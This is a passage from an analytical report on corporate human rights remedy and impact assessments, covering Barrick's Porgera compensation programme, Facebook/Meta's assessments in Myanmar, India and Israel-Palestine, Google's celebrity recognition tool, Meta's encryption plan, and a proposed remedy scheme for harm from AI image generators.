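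Barrick argued that it needed finality and that the waiver only prevented a woman from being compensated twice for the same injury. BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a consultancy that reviewed the programme for Barrick in 2013, added that the waiver allowed the company to apologise formally. But the agreements that women signed contained no apology, only an expression of regret and a denial of liability.

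In July 2013, the UN human rights office advised companies to avoid such waivers as far as possible, though no international standard prohibits them outright, and to keep any waiver as narrow as possible in cases of rape and other gross abuses. Knuckey and Giannini considered this waiver unacceptable, mainly because the women had so little power to negotiate. Most of them met only one lawyer, who worked in the programme's office and was paid from Barrick's funding. She explained the process and told women that they could go to court instead, but she did not advise them on whether a lawsuit abroad was feasible. EarthRights International, a US-based group that represented some of the claimants, said that she did not argue for better packages. Barrick had set aside money for women who wanted their own lawyer, but nobody used it.

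Knuckey and Giannini also proposed an alternative in which a woman would keep her right to sue and a court would deduct the value of the package from any later award. This answers Barrick's point about double recovery, but it would not give the company finality, which Barrick presumably valued more.

### The women with outside lawyers

The 11 women who withdrew from the programme were clients of EarthRights International, which had been preparing to sue Barrick. EarthRights International reports that the two sides announced a settlement in April 2015 for the 11 women and three people whose claims concerned deaths. The terms were confidential, but people in Porgera widely believed that each of the 11 women had received about 200,000 kina. Neither side has confirmed this figure.

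The women who had accepted packages were furious. "They were raped just like us", one of them said. The women asked for another 180,000 kina each, and in June 2015 Barrick offered them 30,000 each. This raised their average total to about 53,600 kina, a little over a quarter of the rumoured settlement. Barrick said the extra money was meant to bring the two groups' compensation broadly into line, but EarthRights denied that it did. In September Barrick told the clinics it did not expect to pay more.

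If the rumour was right, the waiver was worth a great deal. A woman who signed it for 23,630 kina gave up more than she received if she had at least a 12 per cent chance of winning a similar settlement (23,630 divided by 200,000), leaving aside delay and legal costs. A woman with no lawyer probably had a much smaller chance than that, while EarthRights' clients evidently had a far higher one. Knuckey and Giannini found no sign that the 11 women had suffered worse assaults than the others, and the obvious explanation for the gap in payments is that the 11 women's lawyers could credibly threaten to sue.

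### The programme against Principle 31

Principle 31 sets eight criteria for a grievance mechanism, including legitimacy, which requires that the people it serves trust it and that it is accountable for treating them fairly. The clinics found no evidence that Barrick influenced decisions about individual claims, and staff did not give the company claimants' names. But Barrick had designed the programme, paid for it and changed its rules while it was running, and several women thought the programme's lawyer worked for Barrick or Cardno. Barrick said that it had set only a minimum value for the packages and that local experts were free to go higher, but almost every package stayed close to the minimum. The programme was therefore fairly independent in deciding whether a woman's claim was true, but much less independent in deciding what she should receive.

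An accessible mechanism is known to its intended users and helps those who face barriers. Staff relied on word of mouth because a public campaign could have exposed the women who came forward. They received claims at a single office in Porgera during sessions of one or two weeks, with a nominal deadline in May 2013. The concern for privacy was sound, but a woman who lived far away, or who needed time to find an excuse to travel, could easily miss the chance to file a claim, and nobody knows how many did.

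Barrick did better on predictability, which requires making the procedure and its possible outcomes clear. It published a claims manual and several updates, but some women signed believing they would receive the cash every year for three years. Transparency requires keeping claimants informed and giving the public enough information to judge the mechanism's performance. Some women could not get copies of their own papers, and Barrick published only a summary of BSR's 2013 review.

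The programme did worst on equity, meaning reasonable access to the information, advice and expertise a person needs to take part on fair terms. The legal advice was weak, and some women could not read what they signed. An interpreter working for EarthRights found that the programme's own interpreter summarised instead of translating and fell asleep in more than one session.

The outcomes of a rights-compatible mechanism accord with internationally recognised human rights. According to the United Nations guide, remedy can include rehabilitation and punishment of the wrongdoer as well as money. The medical care and counselling counted towards rehabilitation, and some women valued being heard. One said, "Now, I have people to help me." But there were no convictions, Barrick published little about what its guards had done, and the clinics knew of no Barrick staff who had visited the villages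 to apologise.

Barrick Gold's *Continued progress of claims under the Porgera Remediation Framework* describes the packages as tailored to each claimant's circumstances. Most of the agreements Knuckey and Giannini saw were identical or nearly identical, although some women had survived gang rape or more than one attack. One claimant asked for school fees and help with her livelihood. The Independent Expert refused, saying this would encourage a "hand-out mentality", and awarded medical attention, training and support for a small business such as a poultry project.

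Barrick did learn from criticism of the programme, as the seventh criterion requires. It narrowed the waiver and clarified that eligible women could have medical care without signing it. The last criterion is dialogue, which includes consulting the intended users about the design. Barrick consulted many experts, but the clinics thought it consulted too few survivors. Before the programme opened, survivors could have told Barrick that chickens would be an insult and how a husband was likely to find out about a bank account.

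### Where the two reviews agree and differ

In 2015 Barrick hired Enodo Rights, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, to assess the finished programme. Enodo's principal, Yousuf Aftab, lists the method in slides for a lawyers' conference. For *Pillar III on the Ground* (Aftab, 2016), he used 26 indicators based on the Guiding Principles and international law, and interviewed Barrick, Cardno, outside experts and both successful and unsuccessful claimants. In its *Letter to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre*, Enodo says it also hired a human rights lawyer from the Highlands to interview survivors, and that the fieldwork reached remote villages where women might never have heard of the programme.

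Both reviews concluded that the programme had worked badly for many of the women. Enodo Rights' *Executive Summary* (2016) describes a process that claimants did not understand, that did not adequately protect them, and that left many of them "disaffected, stigmatized and abused". These findings are credible partly because Barrick paid for the review and had no wish to hear them. The clinics did not interview a random sample, and by July 2015 many of the women were campaigning for more money, but Enodo independently reached a similar conclusion.

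The two reviews disagree about the cause. Enodo Rights praised Barrick's design for its "rare ambition", blamed errors in carrying it out, and held that international stakeholders shared responsibility for the results. Knuckey and Giannini traced many of the problems to the design, especially the waiver and the lack of consultation with survivors. They have the better case on this point, because even if a contractor had followed Barrick's rules perfectly, the women would still have had to sign away their claims without a lawyer to represent them.

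They disagree most sharply about money. Enodo judged the final remedies "equitable, even generous" under international law. Barrick Gold cites this in its defence and adds that the women received far more than international precedent would suggest. Knuckey and Giannini objected to Barrick's benchmark, the upper range of awards for rape in Papua New Guinea's courts (20,000 to 25,000 kina). The women had also given up claims in Canada, the United States and Australia, where awards would be much higher. Both arguments can be right, because a payment may exceed what international human rights bodies usually award and still be too little for a waiver that applies in every court in the world.

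Critics also questioned Enodo's independence. EarthRights International points out that the UN human rights office had recommended a reviewer whom both the claimants and the company considered credible. Barrick, however, chose both the firm and the committee that oversaw it. MiningWatch Canada's *Barrick Consultant Delivers Biased Report on Inequitable Remedy Mechanism for Rape Victims* calls the review biased. These doubts are a reason to treat Enodo's favourable verdict on the money more cautiously than its criticism of the process.

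Neither the packages nor the settlement dealt with most other grievances at the mine. BSR's *In Search of Justice* (2018), another study that Barrick commissioned, counted a backlog of more than 940 registered cases, not including people who had not yet come forward.

### A remedy scheme for harm by an AI model

At Porgera it was clear which company had to answer for the harm, because its own employees had committed the assaults. An AI developer's responsibility will often be less clear. Suppose a man uses an image generator to make fake sexual pictures of a colleague and sends them around the office. She has never used the generator, and the pictures may not show which model produced them, who built it or which firm ran the service. Even if she finds out, the developer can argue that it is only directly linked to what the man did and so owes her no remedy. A scheme would have to settle in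 advance who answers her claim. For example, the firm that ran the service could pay her first and then recover a share from the developer.

She would also need a realistic way to prove her claim. The Porgera programme could accept a woman's account without a police report, and an AI scheme could likewise accept a claimant's own account of how a picture affected her life. But her testimony cannot show which model made the picture. The records that could show this are on a company's servers, so she would need a right to have them searched, and a rule that missing records count against a company that should have kept them. Since the search could expose other people's conversations, an outside examiner should carry it out and disclose only what the claim requires.

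Barrick let outsiders decide whether each claim was true, but it largely set the amount of compensation itself. An AI compensation scheme should give both decisions to an independent panel that claimants' representatives help appoint. The panel would need its own technical staff to test a developer's account of what its model did. Several developers could fund the panel jointly so that no single company controlled its budget.

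A user may have accepted terms of service that limit the company's liability or rule out a court case, but someone who never used the model has not. A scheme that made her sign a waiver would take away this advantage. The deduction that Knuckey and Giannini proposed would work equally well here, as would paying for a lawyer of her choice who works outside the scheme.

Money alone would not help her much if the pictures kept circulating. She would want the copies removed, the service blocked from making more, and perhaps a written statement for her employer that the pictures were fake. The company can change its own service but cannot delete files from other people's phones. It should also ask her before contacting anyone, because a clumsy notice could spread the story further, much as some families at Porgera learned of the rapes through the payments.

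For a person who never used the model, the hardest requirements to meet are identifying the responsible company and obtaining proof. She has to know which company made the model before she can ask it to search its records, but she may need those records to find out which company it was. Developers could partly solve this by sharing a complaints office, which would take the picture and have each developer check whether its service made it. That would not work if the man had downloaded the model and run it on his own computer, because no company would have a record of what he did. She would then need a fund that pays even when the model can't be identified, and developers would have to agree on who contributes to it.

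## Facebook in Myanmar, India, and Israel and Palestine: assessment after the harm

By 2018 about 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, roughly as many as used the internet, so it was clear which company was involved. The dispute was over whether the company (renamed Meta in 2021) had contributed to violence against the Rohingya through its own conduct and therefore owed them remedy.

### The warnings before 2017

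The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. From August 2017, the security forces killed thousands of them, raped women and girls, and burned hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes how people linked to the military and Buddhist nationalist groups had spent years on Facebook portraying the Rohingya as invaders and dogs.

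Activists had warned Facebook repeatedly since 2012, some of them in person at its headquarters in California. In July 2014 a false post accusing two Muslim men of rape set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. The authorities blocked Facebook there, reportedly after failing to reach its staff. At the time, the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin.

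Facebook also supported a local peace campaign by releasing stickers that users could place on hateful posts. According to an activist involved, Facebook's software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post and showed the post to more people.

In August 2018 a UN fact-finding mission reported that the crimes in Myanmar warranted criminal investigation. According to Euronews (2018), the mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and said its response had been "slow and ineffective", though it had improved in recent months. The mission's staff had tried several times to report a post to Facebook that called a human rights defender a traitor. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times, and some commented that he should be killed. The mission wanted an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

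### What BSR examined

Facebook had already hired BSR, the consultancy that reviewed Barrick's programme at Porgera. BSR carried out its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) between May and September 2018, starting about nine months after the violence began. The Guiding Principles call for an assessment before a company enters a market. Amnesty asked Meta whether it had carried out any due diligence on Myanmar between 2011 and 2017, and Meta declined to answer because of pending lawsuits.

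BSR reviewed documents, interviewed Facebook employees and consulted about 60 other people during two visits to Myanmar, one of them as part of meetings that Facebook had organised. Those consulted included human rights defenders, digital rights activists, officials, trade organisations, start-ups and foreign investors. BSR sensibly kept their names confidential for safety, but it gave only one total, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 60 Facebook posts had endangered. It mentions no visit to the camps in Bangladesh, where most of the Rohingya from northern Rakhine were living by then and where UN investigators had interviewed survivors, and the Bisha assessors had also missed the people who had fled.

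The scope of BSR's assessment excluded past human rights violations and how well Facebook had carried out its own policies. Its findings and recommendations concerned the future, and it judged likelihood over the next five years. This suited a company that wanted a work plan, but the assessment could therefore not establish what Facebook had done wrong in 2017.

### How BSR weighed severity

BSR ranked physical security first, followed by privacy and freedom of expression. It assessed the scope, scale and remediability of each harm, then its likelihood, Facebook's connection to it and Facebook's leverage. BSR rated incitement to violence as severe because it put lives at risk and because deleting a post does not undo an injury. Mistakenly removing a lawful post was usually less severe, since Facebook could restore it. Most of the people BSR consulted had the same priorities. One said that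 people abroad worried more about censorship because they were further from the violence.

The weak point of the assessment was its scope. BSR started from the 20 million people who used Facebook in Myanmar and described those in physical danger as a subset of them. This excluded rightsholders who did not use Facebook, such as a Rohingya farmer without a phone who could be killed in an attack that other people had encouraged on the platform. Amnesty also noticed that BSR's section on discrimination never mentions the Rohingya.

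The same list of priorities included opportunities, such as online shopping that might raise living standards. The Guiding Principles forbid offsetting such benefits against human rights harms, and BSR did not offset them against the violence. But it recommended that Facebook bring its programme for women entrepreneurs to Myanmar and did not recommend compensating anyone.

### Whether Facebook contributed to the violence

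BSR found that Facebook "does not cause or contribute to these risks via its own actions". It considered the company only directly linked to incitement, through users who broke its rules, and so not obliged to provide remedy. But it found that Facebook contributed to violations of free expression when it took down posts by mistake.

BSR described most of the security risks as hateful posts or accounts that Facebook might fail to find and remove, and none as posts that Facebook's software might push to a larger audience. This framing treats deleting a post as the company's own action, but not recommending one. BSR did call for research into how hate speech spread in Myanmar, which suggests it knew distribution mattered.

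Amnesty concluded the opposite, that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the harm. It relied on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, three years after BSR's study. In 2016, researchers at Facebook had written that the company's recommendation systems "grow the problem" of extremism. Amnesty cited this together with the activists' warnings because, under OECD guidance, a company is more likely to have contributed to a harm it could have foreseen.

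Much of this evidence concerns Facebook in general, or dates from after the violence. One internal document about Myanmar attributed 70 per cent of the views of a video by the nationalist monk Wirathu to automatic recommendations, but it dates from 2020. It therefore can't show how many more people saw incitement in 2017 because of the software. Meta is best placed to know, but it again cited the lawsuits when Amnesty asked about the years before 2017.

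Even so, Amnesty has the better argument for classifying the company's role as contribution. The company designed the ranking system and profited from the attention it attracted, and a company can contribute to a harm without being its main cause. Ruggie took a similar view in November 2018, saying that the company's persistent refusal to make substantial changes made the attribution of contribution "inescapable".

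Many readers nevertheless took BSR's assessment for an admission of guilt. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls the assessment "anodyne" and suggests that readers misread it partly because of the note Facebook released with it. In that note, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) wrote that, according to BSR, the company had not done enough before 2018 to prevent people from using Facebook to incite violence. Facebook agreed, but it had not accepted that it had contributed to the violence.

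### What the refugees asked for

In July 2020, seven Rohingya youth groups in the refugee camps in Bangladesh wrote to Facebook's director of human rights. They asked about remedy and what had become of the promises Facebook made after BSR's assessment. After a call with the company, they proposed that it fund a US$1 million project to train Rohingya teachers. More than half of the refugees were children, who had no access to schooling with a recognised curriculum.

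Facebook refused the groups' request in February 2021. It wrote that it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities" and that the projects it supported were usually more closely connected to its products. The groups had asked for remedy, not charity, and Facebook did not explain why it owed them no remedy. Amnesty International calculated that the sum they requested was about 0.002 per cent of Meta's profit in 2021.

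BSR's classification did not help the refugees. BSR had explicitly declined to recommend that Facebook provide remedy, and proposed instead that the company publicise any remedy that became available elsewhere. A finding of contribution would not have forced Facebook to pay, but it would have made it much harder for the company to treat the request as a grant application.

In November 2021 Rohingya groups asked again, this time for scholarships, teachers' pay and a say in how the money was spent. In December other Rohingya claimants sued Meta in the United States and began legal action in Britain, seeking US$150 billion. The youth groups also complained under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Ireland's contact point for such complaints passed the case to its American counterpart in June 2022, and it was still under consideration that August.

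### Which recommendations Facebook carried out

BSR wrote that carrying out its recommendations mattered far more than the assessment. Facebook was quickest to act on content moderation. It had about 60 Myanmar language experts reviewing posts in August 2018 and 99 by November. It began removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence, and it banned 20 people and organisations, including the head of the military, Min Aung Hlaing. It also kept data from the accounts it removed, and said in August 2020 that it had begun giving this data to UN investigators.

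Warofka reported that Facebook itself had found 63 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13 per cent in late 2017. This was progress, but the figure excludes the hate speech the company missed. Suppose users post 100,000 hateful messages and the company removes 2,000, of which it found 1,260 itself. It can report 63 per cent even though 98,000 messages stay up. The actual situation may have been similar, because Facebook acted on only about 2 per cent of hate speech, according to an internal document from July 2019.

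Language was part of the problem in Myanmar. Over 90 per cent of phones there displayed Burmese in Zawgyi instead of Unicode, the international standard, which made it harder to detect harmful content automatically and left other local languages with less support. Facebook stopped offering Zawgyi to new users and worked on converting text between the two systems. People BSR consulted also wanted material in Shan, Karen, Mon and Ta'ang to counter hate speech. A company that moderates some languages better than others gives some people less protection from violence, whatever its rules are. BSR therefore proposed that Facebook decide where to put local teams based on the severity of the risk, its market share and its leverage.

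Meta adopted a human rights policy in March 2021, as BSR had recommended, and has reported on human rights every year since. In recommendations reprinted in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, the UN mission had gone further, asking platforms to base content moderation itself on international human rights law. BSR preferred a separate policy because legal language might make the rules for two billion users harder to follow.

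Facebook also commissioned assessments of Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Cambodia, and released summaries of them in May 2020. The Sri Lankan assessment, like the one on Myanmar, followed anti-Muslim violence.

In a 2021 paper for Harvard's Carr Center, *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal used the Myanmar case to argue that assessments of AI should come before the harm and examine the technology as well as the country where people use it. BSR's study supports both points. It describes Myanmar's laws, politics and history in detail but says little about how Facebook decided which posts to show. An assessor who studies only the country will tend to conclude that "the context is the problem", as one of BSR's interviewees did.

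### India: a summary in place of the study

India has more Facebook users than any other country, and rights groups had long accused the company of tolerating hatred of Muslims there. Meta commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its effects on human rights in India. The project started in March 2020, and its research ended in June 2021. The firm interviewed 40 academics, journalists and people from civil society.

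In January 2022 Human Rights Watch, Amnesty, India Civil Watch International and other groups wrote to Meta to demand the full study. Meta instead published a summary of a few pages that July, in its first annual human rights report. According to the summary, Foley Hoag found that Meta's platforms could be connected to serious risks caused by third parties, including incitement to violence, discrimination and violations of privacy. The study did not examine accusations of bias in content moderation, which was a large omission because critics accused the company of treating politicians from the ruling party leniently.

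Ratik Asokan of India Civil Watch International, who took part in the assessment, told Reuters that the summary looked like an attempt to whitewash the findings. Miranda Sissons, Meta's director of human rights, defended the decision by citing security and the Guiding Principles, under which a company's reporting should not endanger affected people or staff, or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality.

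This defence had some merit, because Meta had employees in India whom the authorities could threaten, whereas it had no staff or offices in Myanmar. But BSR had been able to publish a long study of Myanmar, a more dangerous country, by leaving out its interviewees' names. Meta could have done the same and removed any passages that put its staff at risk. The principle that Sissons cited also calls for enough detail to judge the company's response, but outsiders could not compare Meta's summary with what Foley Hoag had written, or check Meta's later actions against the full list of recommendations.

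### Israel and Palestine: comparing two languages

In May 2021 protests over evictions in East Jerusalem and police raids on the al-Aqsa mosque led to an 11-day war between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts and restricting their accounts. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, called for an independent study of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta hired BSR, which published its findings in September 2022.

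This time BSR looked closely at what Meta had done. It found that Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and left up more content that broke its rules in Hebrew than in Arabic. One cause was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Another was that it did not always send Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. A contractor's employee had also added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a list of blocked terms after finding the name of an armed group, the Al-Aqsa Brigade, on a US government list. As a result, Meta hid the hashtag for one of Islam's holiest sites from search results during a crisis that centred on the site.

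BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression, assembly and political participation, and their right to non-discrimination. Wrongful removals also left marks against users' accounts, which could make their later posts less visible. BSR could compare Meta's treatment of Arabic and Hebrew because it used the company's own data. Interviews alone could have shown that Palestinians felt silenced, but not whether that treatment differed.

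BSR found no deliberate bias at Meta but several cases of unintentional bias, in which its policies affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. Digital rights groups, including the Palestinian organisation 7amleh, replied that they had raised these problems for years, and that a bias becomes intentional when a company knows about it and leaves it in place. They had a point about responsibility, although a company can know about a bias without wanting it. Meta's motive did not change the harm to people whose posts disappeared or the company's duty to correct it.

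Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, said it would study six, and rejected one. It introduced software to detect hostile speech in Hebrew. BSR's study also improved moderation for people in another conflict. Meta's *Human rights report* for 2024 describes a system, used in Sudan among other places, that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect.

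Complaints continued during the next war in Gaza. Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 cases of removed or suppressed content in October and November 2023, all but one of which concerned peaceful support for Palestinians. The organisation had asked users to send in such cases, so the total does not show how often Meta made mistakes or whether it treated Hebrew content differently. That would require another comparison with access to Meta's data. Meta published updates on its work on Israel and Palestine with its annual reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024, but lists none with the report for 2025.

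### Meta's human rights reports now

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful content, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and focused its automated systems on illegal and very serious violations. It now generally waits for users to report less serious ones. Its human rights report for 2024 did not cover these changes because they came just after the reporting period. In April 2025 the Oversight Board said that Meta had announced them hastily and had not made public what human rights due diligence, if any, it had done beforehand.

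Meta's *Human rights report* on 2025, published in August 2026, addresses this in a few lines. Meta says it assessed the risks of the changes before announcing them and took account of safeguards such as user reports and its other policies. It has not published that assessment or said whom it consulted beforehand. If Meta's description is accurate, the company looked for harm in advance, which it had failed to do in Myanmar. But outsiders cannot tell whether it considered, for example, people whose languages its moderators handle badly. Relying on user reports is riskier for them, as many Rohingya found before 2017 when the company left up hateful posts they had reported. Meta says it may still search for hateful content itself in countries in crisis, as it did in Libya.

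The report's list of priorities is also old. Like the report on 2024, the report relies on a company-wide assessment that Meta did in 2022, before it released Llama, its family of language models. That assessment identified eight groups of rights at risk, from freedom of expression to health. In the report on 2024, Meta listed one risk specific to generative AI, that models might process personal data in ways people do not expect. Meta no longer includes this risk among its examples in the later report, although it does discuss chatbots that talk to teenagers about self-harm and apps that create fake nude pictures.

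Meta covers its review of AI models in a separate part of the report. For Llama 4, released in 2025, it mentions filtering the training data and adding safeguards to the model and the software around it. It also summarises its Frontier AI Framework, under which staff identify catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons, work out how someone might use a model to cause them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release. Meta points to an earlier human rights assessment of encryption, but mentions none for Llama 4 or any other model. It did hold public discussions about AI agents with Stanford University. These can reveal what people want from the technology, but they do not identify whom a particular release would harm.

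Meta's chapter on remedy deals mainly with the Oversight Board and notices to users whose posts Meta has restricted. These help people who have an account and a decision to appeal, but not someone like the Rohingya farmer, who was endangered by other people's posts.

At Meta's 2024 annual meeting, some shareholders proposed that the company report on how effectively it was reducing the risks of hate speech, disinformation and incitement in its five largest markets outside the United States. The board opposed the proposal, saying that Meta's existing work and disclosures made such a report unnecessary. The proposal failed. It could not have passed without the support of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who controls a majority of the votes.

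## Google's celebrity recognition and Meta's encryption: assessment before release

BSR studied Myanmar and Israel and Palestine after the harm had occurred, but it has also assessed technology that developers could still change. In 2019 the consultancy advised Google on software that recognises celebrities in video, and Google restricted the product before launching it. Between 2019 and 2021 it studied Meta's plan to encrypt private messages on all its services. Any choice Meta made would protect some people's rights and weaken the protection of others'.

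### Whom Google's software could harm

Google's Celebrity Recognition compared the faces in a customer's pictures and video with licensed photographs of famous people, and identified who appeared in each scene or frame. Media companies such as film studios can own thousands of hours of footage, and they wanted an easier way to find the scenes with a particular actor and reuse old material.

Google hired BSR while its engineers were still developing the tool. The full assessment is unpublished, but BSR's four-page summary, *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), gives the main findings.

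The people most at risk were the celebrities, who were neither Google's customers nor users of the software. BSR argued that even famous actors can be vulnerable, because they attract harassment on a larger scale than most private people, especially over their race, sexuality or politics. Some may have agreed to the use of their image without understanding what that would involve. Someone could use the labelled pictures to make fake or hateful material about them. Children could also end up in the database, since there is no agreed definition of a celebrity.

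The risk also depended on the type of footage. BSR considered mainstream films relatively safe, and news reports, amateur video and CCTV recordings more dangerous. Once governments learned that broadcasters could find a named person in their archives, they might demand the removal of every clip of a politically active singer, or data on where she had been.

In its summary, BSR did not discuss private people the software might mistake for a celebrity, such as a spectator in the background of a football match. These people would have had even less reason than the celebrities to know the tool existed.

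### How Google narrowed the release

BSR advised Google to include only people who had deliberately sought a public role. Google launched the tool in October 2019. In *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, its product managers Barnes and Schwartz (2019) defined celebrities as, among other criteria, actors or athletes who mainly earn their living by choosing to appear on television or in films. This excluded people who become famous against their will, such as the victim of a notorious crime. Google loaded a list of thousands of people and did not let customers add anyone, even for private use. This restriction was probably the most valuable safeguard, because it prevented an employer from adding its staff, or a state broadcaster from adding dissidents, regardless of the terms they signed.

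Google also limited who could buy the tool. A customer had to be an established media or entertainment company, or a partner of one, and Google's staff reviewed each application by hand. The customer had to declare an approved use and accept terms that restricted the software to professionally produced material. These terms ruled out CCTV and amateur video, but Google had little means of checking whether customers obeyed them. So BSR recommended training and regular discussions with customers about actual use and misuse. BSR reported no commitment from Google to do either.

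People on the list could ask Google to remove them, but the form was in the API documentation, a technical manual for programmers, where few actors would come across it. BSR had based its advice on informed consent, which requires that people understand a decision and can take part in it. An opt-out falls short of that because a celebrity who has never heard of the software stays on the list. Google could have written to performers or their agents before the launch.

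Google made these changes before it had any customers, so it did not have to take anything away from them. In *Google's Human Rights by Design* (2019), Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee of BSR wrote that the resulting product had a "significantly lower human rights risk profile". That was a reasonable judgement of the design, but BSR had not tested how the software behaved. Data on its performance went through a separate review, so BSR could not say whether the software misidentified Black actors more often than white ones. BSR also expected celebrities to take complaints to the media company that used the tool, which meant Google might never hear about misuse.

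A customer whom Google turned away could buy celebrity detection elsewhere. VentureBeat noted at the time that Amazon already sold it. BSR recommended that suppliers agree on common standards. Google Cloud withdrew its tool in September 2025, a year after marking it for closure, and gave no reason in its notice.

A better-documented example for AI is hard to find. According to BSR's February 2025 guide, *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment*, BSR and others had carried out many standalone human rights assessments of AI for companies, but nobody had published one in full. BSR referred readers to the Google summary instead. Outsiders can see which of the summary's recommendations Google accepted, but not whether the full study contained others.

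### Meta's plan to encrypt messages

Meta did publish a complete assessment of its encryption plan. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, not the company that carries it. WhatsApp already worked this way, Messenger offered encryption as an option, and Instagram was testing it with a small group.

Mark Zuckerberg announced in March 2019 that Meta would extend encryption to all three services. Meta hired BSR that October. BSR's *Meta's Expansion of End-to-End Encryption* (2022) describes work that continued until September 2021, while Meta was making design decisions. BSR called this timing best practice. The work began early enough to influence how Meta encrypted messages, but only after Zuckerberg had publicly announced that it would encrypt them.

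The rightsholders included Meta's 2.8 billion users and anyone whom those users might harm. BSR considered it impossible to interview a cross-section of them, so it consulted academics and organisations that worked on privacy, violence against women, child protection, terrorism and human trafficking, some of whom reviewed its draft. Even without a representative sample, BSR could have interviewed some of the people with the most at stake, such as journalists under surveillance and adults whose childhood abuse images were still circulating. It acknowledged that later assessments might benefit from hearing from rightsholders directly.

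The risks were hard to rank by severity. With so many users, almost any harm could have a very large scope, while its scale and remediability varied from case to case. BSR also considered nearly all of the risks highly likely, and many already existed on WhatsApp. Companies with general-purpose products used by billions of people will often have this problem, because ranking risks is of little use when most of them are both widespread and likely.

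Meta could also be involved in harm whether or not it encrypted messages. BSR considered that if Meta encrypted them and adopted suitable safeguards, it would be directly linked to crimes that users then committed but would not contribute to them. If Meta left messages unencrypted, it might contribute to harm by failing to protect its users' privacy and security.

### Four tests for scanning messages on a phone

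The UN Guiding Principles do not explain what a company should do when protecting one right restricts another. BSR adapted a method from human rights courts and called it counterbalancing. The aim is to preserve as much of both rights as possible, and any restriction must be legitimate, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

Suppose a man sends a friend a photograph of child sexual abuse that investigators have already catalogued. On an unencrypted service, Meta compares pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and reports matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. Encryption would hide the photograph from Meta's servers. Under a proposal called client-side scanning, the man's phone would make the comparison and report the match.

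A restriction is legitimate if it has a proper purpose and addresses a precise threat. Scanning for child abuse images easily meets this test, because nearly every country criminalizes the conduct and anyone who shares an image violates the child again.

A restriction is necessary only if the company cannot achieve the same purpose by other means. Whether Meta needs to scan messages therefore depends on the purpose. To stop adults from grooming children, it can look for suspicious behaviour, such as an adult contacting children in a different city, without reading messages. It can also make it easier for children to report someone. But these measures would not reliably stop the catalogued photograph from circulating, and BSR knew of no way to do that fully without detecting and blocking it.

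Proportionality calls for the least intrusive restriction that works. BSR judged that any method that weakened encryption would fail this test, because it would reduce the privacy of all the service's users to catch a small number of offenders. It thought that homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, might pass one day. Meta's researchers found that checking a single message this way would take about 20 million seconds, or more than seven months.

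The non-discrimination test is whether a restriction burdens some groups more than others. Meta would scan everyone's messages, but cheap phones might not be able to handle the extra computation. If scanning weakened encryption, people with little money or technical knowledge would also find it hardest to move to a more secure service.

BSR then considered how governments might use a scanning system. The phone compares pictures with whatever is in the database, so a government could order Meta to add a cartoon that mocked its president. Critics had made a similar argument in 2009 against PhotoDNA, a system for detecting abuse images on ordinary servers, and their fears did not come true. BSR thought the danger greater now because many more governments regulate online content. It noted that Apple had announced a plan in August 2021 to scan photographs on phones, then delayed it after similar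 objections. BSR concluded that Meta should keep looking for a method that left encryption intact, assess it separately before using it, and reject even a feasible one if it was likely to cause a significant loss of free expression.

The tests made BSR's reasoning clear enough for readers to find its weak points. BSR also applied them in reverse, asking whether Meta could justify restricting children's protection for the sake of everyone's privacy. It considered the non-discrimination test irrelevant, reasoning that the harm would not fall disproportionately on any group. This is hard to accept, since the victims of child abuse are children, and BSR itself listed children among the vulnerable groups. The finding on necessity was also uncertain. It relied on detecting suspicious behaviour and prompting users to report abuse, but BSR wrote elsewhere in the assessment that such methods were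 at an early stage and that their effectiveness needed more study.

### What Meta accepted

BSR made 45 recommendations. Meta (2022) committed to carrying out 34 of them and parts of four more, said it would study the feasibility of six, and declined one. It agreed to test its reporting tools with children, to keep parental controls on its messaging app for under-13s if it encrypted the app, and to make it harder for strangers to contact large numbers of people. It had already simplified reporting, and users were sending nearly 50 per cent more reports than a year earlier.

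Meta declined one recommendation, which was to continue investigating client-side scanning. BSR had left open whether future technology could make such scanning acceptable, but Meta ruled it out. It argued that people who use encrypted messaging expect nobody else to learn anything about what they write, so even a method that left the encryption mathematically intact would violate that expectation.

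The totals overstate how far Meta agreed with BSR. Meta counted a recommendation as accepted if steps it had already taken satisfied it. One of the 34 accepted recommendations was to review the human rights effects of any scanning method that preserved encryption before using it. Meta had just declined to look for such a method, but agreed to review one if somebody else brought it forward. One of the four recommendations it partly accepted was for outside organisations to audit the software that looks for abusive accounts and content. Meta rejected third-party audits as neither appropriate nor effective and offered internal assessments instead. It also made no firm commitment to publish how much abuse it detected on its messaging services, and how accurately, by region and age group.

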